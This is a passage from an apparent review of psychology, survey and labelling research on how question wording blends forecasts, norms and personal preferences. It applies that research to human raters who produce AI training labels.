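Tobia first asked 48 people what amount would be reasonable for each of Bear and Knobe's 20 quantities, and compared the answers with the averages and ideals that Bear and Knobe had collected. The reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20. In a second experiment, another 59 people imagined themselves on a jury, and the reasonable amount lay between the two for 18. A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities from legal disputes, and the same was true for 11 of them. For example, participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks,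 the ideal delay at 7 and a reasonable delay at 10.

"Reasonable" seems to depend more on the ideal than "normal" does. Across the same 20 quantities, the standardized weights for "normal" were 0.70 on the average and 0.33 on the ideal, while for "reasonable" they were 0.57 and 0.48. With the legal quantities and no mention of a jury, the average did not contribute statistically significantly. The evidence ratio favoring a model with both terms over one with only the ideal was just 2.2, so this condition gives little support to a blend of the two.

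Tobia considers a rival explanation, that people think only about ideals but allow for disagreement by averaging several of them. If so, the reasonable amount should fall on either side of the ideal equally often, but it nearly always fell on the side of the average. Tobia grants that this does not refute the rival explanation. Another possibility is that a reasonable delay is the longest one a court should tolerate. That limit could lie between the ideal and the average even if nobody had thought about the average.

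### One concept or two meanings

A mean answer of 3 hours of television can arise in two ways. Each participant may think of an amount between the usual and the ideal, or some may take "normal" to mean usual and answer 4 while others take it to mean acceptable and answer 2. Bear and Knobe favour the first explanation and think that people have a single idea of what is normal, which combines the usual and the ideal. Philosophers usually hold that the word is ambiguous between a statistical sense and a normative one.

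In *A new ‘normal’*, Keller defends the standard view against Jon Bebb, who argued in 2023 that there is no good reason to hold it. Both philosophers use a test for ambiguity that applies a word in two senses at once. If one person owns a baseball bat and another owns the flying animal, it sounds like a joke to say that both own a bat. In Bebb's example, Brian drives a car with four wheels and Diane never exceeds the speed limit. Bebb finds nothing odd in calling them both normal drivers and concludes that the test reveals no ambiguity.

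The sentence does sound odd to Keller. It sounds odder still to say that normal ways of reasoning include both a valid but rare method and a common fallacy. Keller admits that disagreements about how a sentence sounds are hard to settle, so adds an argument that does not depend on the test. "Regular" and "standard" have the same two senses, though Bebb had thought that no other words were ambiguous in this way. The senses are related because a regularity is a pattern people tend to follow and a rule is one they ought to follow.

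Rewording the question can help test whether "normal" is ambiguous or expresses one blended concept. If it is ambiguous, answers to the original question should form two clusters. Adding "in the sense of usual" should move answers to the average, and adding "in the sense of acceptable" should move them to whatever people find acceptable. If people have one blended concept, most individual answers should lie between the two, and replacing "normal" with "regular" should not split them. A definition might also work less well, because a rater would have to put aside her usual idea instead of choosing between two familiar ones. On either view, asking for the average or the ideal by name is safer. Questionnaire writers have a similar problem with "expect", which can mean to predict or to require.

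The stagnar results could mean that each participant blended the average and the ideal, or that some participants aimed for one and some for the other. Of the lengths that participants called normal, 73% were on the ideal side of the average, 74% were on the average side of the ideal, and 47% were between the two. If half the participants had aimed for the average and half for the ideal, with small errors in both directions, half of each group would have landed between the two values, and the expected figures would be 75%, 75% and 50%. These are close to the observed figures, but a blended concept with larger errors could produce the same results, and the answers did vary a great deal. A plot of individual answers would be a better test.

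The best evidence that people blend the common and the good into one concept of normality comes from judgments that don't use the word "normal". Bear and Knobe cite an experiment by Egré and Cova, who told people that half the children in a fire had died and half had survived. Participants agreed more readily that "many" had died than that "many" had survived. In *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease*, whether people called a condition a disease depended on both how common it was and how good or bad it was. The effect of frequency disappeared once the researchers controlled for how normal the condition seemed. This suggests that people use an idea of normality even when nobody asks about it, though it doesn't show whether they have one blended idea or separate ideas of the common and the good.

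### When people want an outcome

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope may have raised their expectations, but voters may also back the candidate they think will win, or the same information may shape both their preferences and their forecasts. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it.

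Most of these experiments used games of chance. In 1951 Marks told children what share of a pack were picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. When the share was 10%, almost half expected a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Two years later Irwin found a much smaller effect among university students, of whom 61% expected a card that would win points and 48% expected one that would lose points.

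Across 12 samples of adults, the odds that a person predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when the outcome was desirable. If 40% of people would predict a card they did not want, about 60% would predict it if they wanted it. The effect appeared largest when the chances were even, but the differences between probabilities were not statistically significant. Paying people to be accurate or instructing them to be made little difference, but few studies tested this.

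When participants gave a probability or a confidence rating instead of a prediction, the effect almost disappeared, averaging 0.01 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people asked for a probability just repeat the odds they have been told, while a yes-or-no prediction leaves more room for their wishes to influence the answer. People may also need less evidence to predict something good than something bad. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that supported a similar account, called biased guessing, in which people judge the odds realistically but favor the outcome they want when they have to guess.

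There is less evidence on more realistic events. Krizan and Windschitl could calculate effects for only five such experiments, all of which asked for probabilities, and the average effect was 0.20. In two of them, participants rated their own team's chances in a darts contest 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. In another, participants were too optimistic about a teammate on easy trivia topics and too pessimistic on hard ones. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey and colleagues, 2011) followed football fans' predictions through a season and found that they were as optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks, so experience does not necessarily remove the bias.

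A preference label resembles the card predictions more than the probability judgments, because the rater has to pick one of two options. If she thinks two replies are equally likely to be correct, she may call the one she likes correct. Asking her for a percentage might reduce this effect, but the card experiments are weak evidence for that because their participants knew the true odds, and raters aren't told the odds that a medical claim is right. She also gains nothing if the reply she likes turns out to be true, so her wish may be weaker than a gambler's. On the other hand, Krizan and Windschitl think people restrain their wishes when somebody can check their judgment against the facts, and a rater may never learn whether she was right.

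Values can affect a prediction even when the person has no stake in the outcome. In *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples*, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz told children whether longer or shorter items were better and asked them to predict an item drawn at random. The children used this information, although it had no bearing on a random draw. Earlier researchers had found that adults asked for the first amount that comes to mind give one between the average and the ideal. Samples from language models have since shown the same pattern.

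### From common to right

People also reason in the opposite direction and treat what is common as right. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, 747 participants (children aged 4 to 9 and adults) judged individuals that did not behave like the rest of their invented animal species or social group. Children said it was wrong for an individual to act differently from its kind, even when the kind was an animal species. The judgments depended on how much participants saw the pictured individuals as representative of a category.

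*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes findings that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does not copy what an adult did, and that children aged 4 to 13 disapprove of people who differ from their group. Among adults in 30 European countries, ratings of how common a behaviour is correlate with ratings of how justifiable it is. This correlation could arise because people infer that common behaviour is right, but also because they do more of what they already think is right, or overestimate how many others share their standards.

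Bear and Knobe cite a study by Roberts and colleagues in which children learned that members of a group always eat orange berries and concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. The effect was much weaker in adults, if it existed at all. Bear and Knobe suggest that children may find it harder than adults to distinguish the usual, the ideal and the normal.

Children do not always confuse how things are with how they should be, either. Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes (2025), in *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes*, found that children wrongly expected useful features to be more common in a species than less useful ones, but the same children did not disapprove of animals without those features.

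If adult raters infer that what is common is right, they will tend to approve of replies that look like the ones they usually see. This would be one source of typicality bias, the tendency to rate familiar or predictable text above equally good but less usual text. None of these experiments tested this explanation. Disapproving of a person who breaks with a group differs from disliking an unusual sentence, and people may also prefer familiar text because it is easier to read.

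### From the laboratory to paid rating

Recruitment is a smaller problem here than in much of psychology, because Bear and Knobe's participants and Tobia's were already doing small online tasks for money, as many raters do. But a company may screen its raters, train them on written guidelines and check their answers, none of which was done with the participants. A guideline that defines "reasonable" could remove most of the blend of likely and desirable, or replace it with the company's own blend. We can't learn which from vignettes presented without guidelines.

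Raters also compare replies that don't lie on a single scale. A researcher can see whether one answer about hours of television falls between two others, but two replies about back pain differ in accuracy, length and warmth, and no point on a scale corresponds to the average reply. The weight of 0.33 on the ideal therefore can't be applied to a preference label. It describes how group means vary across 20 quantities, not how much of any one person's answer came from her values.

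Time pressure may also matter. Bear and Knobe mention studies in which adults who had to answer quickly let moral considerations affect questions that did not seem to be about morality. A rater paid by the task has a reason to hurry, so she might blend what is likely with what is desirable more than an unhurried participant would. But she also judges hundreds of similar pairs, and practice could make her better at keeping the two apart. To find out, researchers would need to vary the wording and the time limit while trained raters judged real replies.

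## Survey research on expectations, norms and other people's opinions

Survey researchers have also found respondents mixing what is likely with what is desirable on questionnaires in actual use, and in several cases they rewrote the questions. Most of their studies are less tightly controlled than Bear and Knobe's experiments, but in some the researchers could check the answers against an outcome, such as an election result or an official statistic.

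### What firms will do and what they should do

In 1988 the marketing researchers Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry published SERVQUAL, a questionnaire that measures the quality of services such as banking and repairs. It has 22 pairs of items, each with a scale from 1 to 7. In each pair, the customer rates what she expects of firms in that business (E) and how well one particular firm performs (P). The quality score is the difference:

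$$Q = P - E$$

Suppose a customer rates her bank 5 for answering the phone quickly. She thinks banks in general will earn only a 3, because most of them keep her waiting, but that they should earn a 7. Her bank scores +2 if she takes "expect" as a request for a forecast, and −2 if she takes it as a request for a standard.

The service-quality survey SERVQUAL was meant to measure expectations as a standard, defined as what customers feel a firm should offer, rather than as a forecast. The first version of the items used the word "should", which produced implausibly high ratings, so in 1991 its developers rewrote them to describe what excellent companies "will" do. The new wording is hardly clearer, since a customer can still read it as a forecast about good firms or as a description of an ideal one.

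In *Consumer Expectations and the Measurement of Perceived Service Quality*, Teas (1993) examined whether these ratings differ from the other kinds of expectation that marketing researchers measure. Preliminary evidence suggested that they may not, which would make the difference score hard to interpret. A companion article in the *Journal of Marketing* listed six things a respondent might be rating: how important the feature is, how well she predicts firms will do, the ideal, what she deserves, what is fair for the price, and the least she would tolerate. Subtraction also gives the same score, −1, to a firm that scores 2 against an expectation of 3 and a firm that scores 6 against an expectation of 7, though few customers would call them equally good.

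In *A Dynamic Process Model of Service Quality* (1993), Boulding, Kalra and colleagues measured what customers thought would happen separately from what they thought should happen. In their model, a customer's perception of a service depends on both expectations and on what happened at her latest contact with the firm. They tested the model in a laboratory experiment that followed participants over time, and then in a field survey. For the same service, customers who had predicted better service perceived it as better, while those who had thought the service should be better perceived it as worse.

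This result suggests that blending is more serious than ordinary noise. Suppose that each extra point of "will" raises perceived quality by 0.3 and each extra point of "should" lowers it by 0.3. If half the respondents read "expect" as "will" and half read it as "should", the two effects roughly cancel, and a researcher would conclude that expectations don't matter. A preference label could hide two strong, opposing influences in the same way.

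Some researchers responded by dropping the expectation items, as in SERVPERF, a rival questionnaire that records only performance. Elliott found in *Assessing Service Quality* that SERVQUAL may still be more useful to managers who want to diagnose a problem, because a low rating matters more where customers want a lot. SERVQUAL's developers instead divided the concept of expectation further, into the service a customer desires, the service she would accept as adequate, and the service she predicts.

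### One's own answer as evidence about others

A company can ask a rater what she prefers and then what most users would prefer. Her two answers will usually be related, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether they should be.

In 1977 Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed estimated that about 62% of their fellow students would agree, while those who refused estimated about 33%. Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do.

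The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that such a gap need not be a mistake. A student who knows nothing about her fellow students still knows what one student did, namely herself. If she starts by treating every possible share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives an estimate of 2/3 after she agrees and 1/3 after she refuses. This gap of 33 percentage points is slightly larger than the one Ross and colleagues found. If she has also observed n other students, the gap that her own choice should make falls to

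$$\frac{1}{n+3}$$

With 20 others, that is about 4 points.

The dispute is therefore about how much weight people give their own answer compared with a stranger's. Krueger and Clement tested this in 1994 by showing participants how other people had answered. Participants still relied more on their own answers, even when the researchers had explained the bias to them. Some projection is reasonable, but people seem to overdo it.

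Like Dawes's student, a rater who knows little about a company's users should give an honest forecast that leans towards the reply she likes. Asking her separately what users would prefer therefore doesn't remove her own taste from the answer, but it lets the company measure the lean by comparing the forecasts of raters who like reply A with those of raters who like reply B.

### Whom voters support and whom they expect to win

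*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) uses data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that typically interviews voters about a month before a presidential election. Respondents said whom they would vote for and, separately, which candidate they thought would carry their state. The paper compares both answers from 13,208 people with the results of 345 state races between 1952 and 2008.

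The candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 80.9% of the races, while the candidate most respondents supported won in 69.3%. These were different candidates in 76 races, and the expected candidate won about three-quarters of those. When Rothschild and Wolfers combined expectations and support to forecast the vote share, the best mixture gave about 90% of the weight to expectations.

Their explanation is that each voter knows something about other voters. Suppose she forms her expectation by polling m people informally, herself included. If a candidate will receive a share v of the vote, the chance that she expects that candidate to win is approximately

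$$\Phi\left(2\sqrt{m}\,\left(v-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The data imply an m of about 11. Friends tend to vote alike, so Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that a voter would need to know the intentions of about 20 people in her circle to learn as much as she would from 11 people chosen at random.

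If a candidate will win with 55% of the vote, about 55% of respondents support the candidate, but the formula implies that about 63% expect a victory. The average state sample had only 38 people. If their answers were independent, a majority would support the winner about 73% of the time and expect that candidate to win about 95% of the time. The real advantage of asking about expectations was smaller, partly because many races were closer than this example and people in one sample often lived near one another.

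Expectations also followed preferences. Among respondents who intended to vote for one of the two main candidates, 70.9% expected their own candidate to carry the state. This resembles the pattern among Roosevelt's and Hoover's supporters in 1932, but part of it would occur without any wishful thinking, because each voter is one of the 11 people in her own informal poll. Under the simple model, 62.6% of voters in a tied race would expect their own candidate to win, so supporters of the two parties would differ by about 25 percentage points in how often they expected a Democratic victory. A fuller model, with shared news and like-minded friends, implies a difference of about 15 points. The observed difference was about 40 points. Wishful thinking, voters switching to the likely winner, and the excessive projection that Krueger and Clement found could account for some of the rest.

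A sample does not have to resemble the electorate for the expectation question to work. Rothschild and Wolfers made forecasts using only Democratic voters, or only Republican ones, and report that these forecasts were surprisingly accurate. They first had to correct for each party's optimism. Democratic voters overstated the general expectation of a Democratic win by about 20 percentage points, and Republican voters understated it by about 11. The researchers could make this correction because they had decades of results to calibrate it on. A company with an unrepresentative pool of raters could do something similar, but only after comparing many earlier forecasts with what users chose.

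The expectation question also needs respondents who have had a chance to learn something. Rothschild and Wolfers collected other polls, from several countries, that had included both questions:

| Time before the election | Expectation question right | Intention question right | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | 83.4% | 75.7% | 338 |
| 91 to 180 days | 73.6% | 56.0% | 91 |
| More than 180 days | 47.8% | 62.9% | 205 |

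In polls taken more than six months before an election, people's expectations about who would win were no more accurate than chance. Rothschild and Wolfers aren't sure why, though many of those polls were taken a year or more before the vote, when few people would have discussed it with friends.

The method has a mixed record in later elections. In 2016 Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck used voters' expectations to predict that Hillary Clinton would win the presidency with 362 electoral votes, but she lost. In October 2024 Leiter and Lewis-Beck reported four polls in which more Americans expected Donald Trump than Kamala Harris to win, and he did. Rajski (2024), in *The effect of individual and contextual characteristics on citizen forecasts' accuracy*, notes that success rates vary and suggests that this may be due to both the forecasters and the difficulty of the race.

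Raters are probably worse placed than voters to predict what other people will choose. Voters have talked to people who will vote, and they learn the result. A rater may never have met a user of the product, and companies rarely tell her which reply users chose. She may know only her own opinion and those of a few other raters.

### What people do, what they approve of and what they think others approve of

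Predictions about other people's moral views need a further distinction. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), and later work, separates three beliefs that questionnaires about social norms often run together. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. A personal normative belief is the respondent's own view of what one ought to do. For a survey about latrine use, one of the practices she has studied, suitable items might be:

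| Belief | Sample item | Judgment in a rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical expectation | Out of ten households in your village, how many use a latrine? | Factual expectation |
| Normative expectation | Out of ten people in your village, how many think that everyone ought to use one? | Predicted opinion |
| Personal normative belief | Do you think that everyone ought to use one? | Normative judgment |

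Bicchieri counts a practice as a social norm only if people prefer to follow it on condition that enough others follow it and enough others think they should. A villager who would use a latrine whatever her neighbours did or thought is acting on conviction or habit. If villagers already agree that latrines are good but believe that their neighbours don't care, persuading them that latrines are good will change little.

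People's own views can differ widely from the views they expect others to hold. In a 2020 article, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott reported that most of the young married men they surveyed privately in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. A survey that asked only about the men's own views, or only about what they thought other men believed, would have missed this gap. They also reported that correcting the mistake made the men more willing to help their wives look for work.

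In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber introduced a way to pay people for reports about norms. They recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to read about a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the decider can give or take, so the possible final divisions are the same.

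Participants rated how socially appropriate each action was, choosing from very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end of a session, the researchers picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the room. They left out a neutral option because participants who only wanted to match might have chosen it for reasons unrelated to norms.

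The next table gives some of the mean ratings, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

| Final division (decider, stranger) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give nothing: −0.80 | Take $5: −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2: −0.44 | Take $3: −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4: 0.14 | Take $1: −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5: 0.87 | Take nothing: 0.93 |

Participants rated taking as worse than giving even when both left the stranger with the same amount. Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict how other people would play for real money. They assumed that the value of an action a to the decider is

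$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

where π(a) is the money the decider keeps, V is what that money is worth to the decider, N(a) is the mean rating, and γ is how much the decider cares about norms. This formula accounted for changes in behaviour across several versions of the game. By their estimate, people would give up about $5 to do something appropriate rather than something inappropriate.

N is a forecast of opinion and may differ from what anyone thinks is right. A participant who sees nothing wrong with taking $3 should still call it very inappropriate if she thinks most people in the room will. Krupka and Weber accept this. They designed the payment so that participants would not report their own preferences, and they define a social norm as a shared perception. The method therefore suits their purpose, but it would be a mistake to treat the ratings as participants' own convictions.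 If Saudi men had been paid to match one another's answers, they might well have reported a disapproval that few of them felt.

Paying participants to match others' answers also exaggerates agreement. If every participant believes that 55% of the others will answer "very inappropriate" and 45% "somewhat inappropriate", every participant should choose "very inappropriate", and the answers will be unanimous. Because the others are also trying to match, each participant is predicting their predictions, which may be even further from what the others themselves believe.

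Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings from deciders, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the role made no difference. They take this as support for the method. The result is good evidence that self-interest does not distort the ratings. But forecasts of common opinion would also be the same for all three groups, so the result doesn't answer the objection that the ratings are such forecasts.

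A company that pays or keeps raters according to how often they agree with other raters is running a version of this game, whether it means to or not. A rater who thinks the short reply about back pain is better, but expects her colleagues to choose the long one, has a reason to choose the long one. The company would learn little from the resulting high agreement about what the raters prefer.

### Paying for correct answers

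Paying people to match others' answers moves their own answers towards the opinion they predict others hold, whereas paying them for accuracy should move their answers towards what they themselves believe. Political scientists have tested the effect of paying for accuracy using factual questions about the economy. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved since 1980, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats.

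Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked whether partisans believe such answers. They ran two experiments within national surveys, each with five questions about topics such as unemployment and the federal debt. In 2004 they offered some of 618 respondents $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 they offered a third of 1,511 respondents $2 per correct answer and showed another third a message saying that accurate answers were important for the research. Payment and the message each reduced the difference between the parties by about half. They conclude that ordinary survey answers mix what partisans know with what they would like to be true, and that many partisans treat a question about facts as a question about opinions.

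A smaller gap does not show that the remaining answers are more accurate. In the related task of sorting statements into facts and opinions, people tend to call a statement a fact if they agree with it. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* covers research on this task, and its title indicates that reducing the partisan slant did not make people better at it.

Researchers also disagree about what the payment removes. A respondent may say that unemployment rose, though she knows it fell, to support her party, which political scientists call expressive responding. She may not have an answer and make a guess that favours her party. Or she may sincerely believe that unemployment rose. Payment gives the expressive respondent a reason to be truthful and the guesser a reason to think harder, but it can't give the sincere respondent information she lacks. If payment halves the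 gap, that therefore doesn't show that half of it was insincere.

Several experiments have found much less expressive responding than Prior and colleagues' results might suggest:

- Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tried several ways to reduce it on political rumours, including the rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and found that it was rare.
- Payment only slightly reduced the partisan divide over facts in an experiment by Peterson and colleagues, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. Participants who could earn money were also just as likely to consult news sources that favoured their party.
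- Graham and Yair (2023) studied the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Unusually among political misperceptions, most of the people who endorsed it seemed to mean it.

Payment may have especially little effect on how people answer unfamiliar questions. When American conservatives and liberals judged statements about social science that only experts could be expected to know, 66% to 78% of the gap between their answers remained, even with more money at stake than in earlier studies. This is a problem for human feedback because raters often have to judge medical or technical claims they have never seen before.

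Studies that pay people for accurate forecasts have produced conflicting results. Matthew Graham paid people for correct predictions about the economy after Trump's victory in 2024, a task whose answers nobody could look up. He found no evidence of expressive responding, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. But in a survey experiment on inflation that ran through the same election, payment reduced the partisan gap in forecasts by roughly 70%. Differences in the questions or the payments could explain the contrast, but nobody has settled which. In a 2026 review of two decades of this research, Graham calls for experiments that isolate why respondents give partisan answers, according to PoliSciData's summary.

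Researchers also disagree about which answer to collect. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the evidence for insincere answers is limited, and that answers given for money may not be the views that guide behaviour outside the survey. A voter may concede for $2 that unemployment fell and still vote as if it had risen. Likewise, a rater may identify the accurate reply when paid to, even though she would have followed the other one as a user. The unpaid answer may therefore be better evidence about what users will do, even though the paid answer is better evidence about the facts.

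### Rules for wording a rating question

These cases support some fairly definite advice for a company that wants to know which judgment it has collected.

- Use a verb that fits only one judgment. "Which reply will most users choose?" and "Which reply should the system give?" are safer than any question about what a rater expects. Boulding and colleagues' result is the best reason to take the trouble, because opposite effects can cancel in a combined answer.
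- Say whose opinion the rater has to predict. "Most users" could mean people with back pain, everyone who uses the product, or people like the rater.
- Collect the rater's own preference along with her prediction, and check the predictions against users' choices whenever those become available. Without such a check, a company can see that predictions lean towards preferences but can't tell how much of the lean to remove.
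- Pay for accuracy only where someone can establish the correct answer, and pay for agreement only to obtain a prediction. Preferences and convictions have no answer key, so a flat fee is safer, although some scoring rules try to reward honest answers by using predictions of other people's. Where payment is impractical, a plain request for accuracy is worth trying, since it worked about as well as $2 per answer for Prior and colleagues.
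- Keep the separate answers even if training requires a single score. Nobody can recover a customer's standards and her experience from a SERVQUAL difference of −1, and a combined score for accuracy and warmth has the same defect.

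## Labelling experiments that ask for a fact or for a verdict

A company that keeps its raters' separate answers still has to combine them when it needs a single decision. One common method is to ask raters only about facts and then apply a rule to their answers, such as removing any forum comment that contains a threat. Labelling experiments show that the result often differs from the verdict people give when asked for one directly, contrary to what the method assumes.

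### Reporting features and judging violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct, each prohibiting three features. For each code they took 2,000 photographs or short texts from existing datasets. They recruited 3,373 people on Mechanical Turk, and 20 people judged each item in each version of the task.

One group answered yes or no to whether an item had each of the three features, without learning that there was a rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting any yes as a violation. Another group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified the decision. The first group made factual judgments and the second made normative ones, although both were based on the same three features.

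| Setting | Features that break the rule | Average gap, in either direction | Average excess of violations built from feature reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
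| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points | Under 8 points |

The last column is more reliable. With 20 people in each group, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 points on an item that 30% of people would call a violation, so much of the 10-point gap for clothes and comments could be noise. But chance gaps go in both directions and cancel out over 2,000 items, while the excess of violations remained in all four settings.

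Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately at the usual 5% threshold. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but on only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than chance would produce. The figure for meals probably understates how often the groups differ, because with so few answers per item the test detects a difference of 10 violations to 3 but misses one of 10 to 5. Among contentious items, where the people reporting features disagreed by at least 20%, the highest share was 63%, again for meals.

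Comments are the closest of the four settings to a chat model's replies, so the figure for meals is a poor guide to preference labels. Balagopalan and colleagues also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. A random sample would contain more clear cases and probably show smaller gaps.

To test whether the people reporting features had lacked context, a third group answered the feature questions with a line of explanation, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", where an outfit that is modest at a party may look revealing. Their answers still differed from the direct verdicts in all four settings. The explanation made no significant difference for meals and dogs, and for comments it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. On a subsample, Balagopalan and colleagues also asked whether items complied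 with the rule instead of whether they violated it, and found no significant difference.

### Why the direct verdicts were milder

Part of the gap could be arithmetic. Suppose a meal breaks no rule, but each feature question has a 10% chance of a mistaken yes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a participant makes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^3 = 0.271$$

A participant who makes a single overall judgment, also with a 10% chance of error, will report a violation only 10% of the time. The 17-point difference is as large as the excess for meals and dogs, even though everyone in the example is equally strict. The inflation would be smaller if the same careless people made all the mistakes, and would disappear if the mistakes always occurred together.

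The answers about single features are weaker evidence against this than they seem. No errors add up within one feature, and for 11 of the 12 features, people who judged the rule reported the feature less often than people who had never heard of the rule. But the people who judged the rule reported features after giving their verdict, as reasons for it. A participant who has just judged that a meal follows the rule would contradict herself by marking it as high in sugar. Milder verdicts would therefore produce fewer feature reports, whatever had made the verdicts milder. In the example above, if the 10% who saw a violation each named one feature, each feature would be reported about 3% of the time instead of 10%.

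Another check gives some evidence against the arithmetical explanation. On a subsample, Balagopalan and colleagues compared verdicts given before the feature questions with verdicts given after them and found no significant difference. If going through the features one by one were enough to create extra violations, participants who answered the feature questions first should have found more violations. But this is a null result on part of the data, and these participants knew what their answers were for.

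Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. Expected utility theory makes this precise. If a false accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation, a participant should report a violation only when her probability for it exceeds

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and with c = 2 it is 67%. A participant who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large should therefore say yes when asked about its size and no when asked whether it breaks the rule, even though her belief is the same in both cases. On this account, even a yes-or-no answer to a factual question depends on a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

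Testing a rule with only one prohibited feature would separate the explanations, because errors could not add up across features, but all four codes had three. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would also help, because a participant who only raises her threshold would give the same probability in both tasks. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that the two procedures disagree is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they do.

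### What trained models learned from each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on direct verdicts for new items. The classifiers trained on feature reports were less accurate and more often called an acceptable item a violation. On average, training on feature reports reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing the text model with a larger one improved accuracy by about 2 points, while training the small model on direct verdicts instead improved it by about 5.5. Results for comments varied a lot between runs.

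Testing against direct verdicts partly guarantees this outcome, since a model does best on the kind of label it learned from. That test makes sense if the goal is to reproduce what people would decide. But if the raters stand in for a company that wants its rule applied literally (Coyne's extension role), their leniency is an error and the feature reports may be the better labels.

### Instructions that invite or exclude personal views

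Two years earlier, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested a different contrast, between asking raters for their own view and asking them to apply somebody else's. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' κ |
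|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Most answers in the first group went to one of the two labels, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The observed 73.9% is only slightly higher.

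The third group is the most informative. Its members were asked whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, but had only a short definition to apply. They disagreed with each other as much as people who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. Röttger and colleagues infer that they fell back on their own views. This is some of the evidence Coyne asked for on how instructions affect raters, and it suggests that an impersonal question does little without detailed guidance. Wording alone did change answers in Bear and Knobe's experiments, where the word "average" kept ideals out of people's answers, but people already share an idea of what an average is, and they don't share criteria for hate speech.

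High agreement shows that the guidelines led raters to apply the same standard, but Röttger and colleagues don't treat it as proof that the guidelines define hate speech well, and it isn't. They recommend giving raters detailed guidelines when a company needs one policy applied consistently, and asking for their personal views when researchers want to know how opinions vary. They think the worst datasets come from projects that never chose between the two approaches.

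The two papers use the word "descriptive" for different things. Röttger and colleagues call labelling descriptive when it records raters' own beliefs, including moral ones, and prescriptive when raters apply a written standard. Balagopalan and colleagues call it descriptive when raters report features without judging whether a rule was broken. By that definition, both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches are descriptive, because they ask whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a rule. That classification is debatable, since calling a post hateful is close to condemning it. A dataset with "descriptive labels" could therefore contain either opinions or reports of features, and users have to check what question the raters were asked.

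### What a rater has in mind

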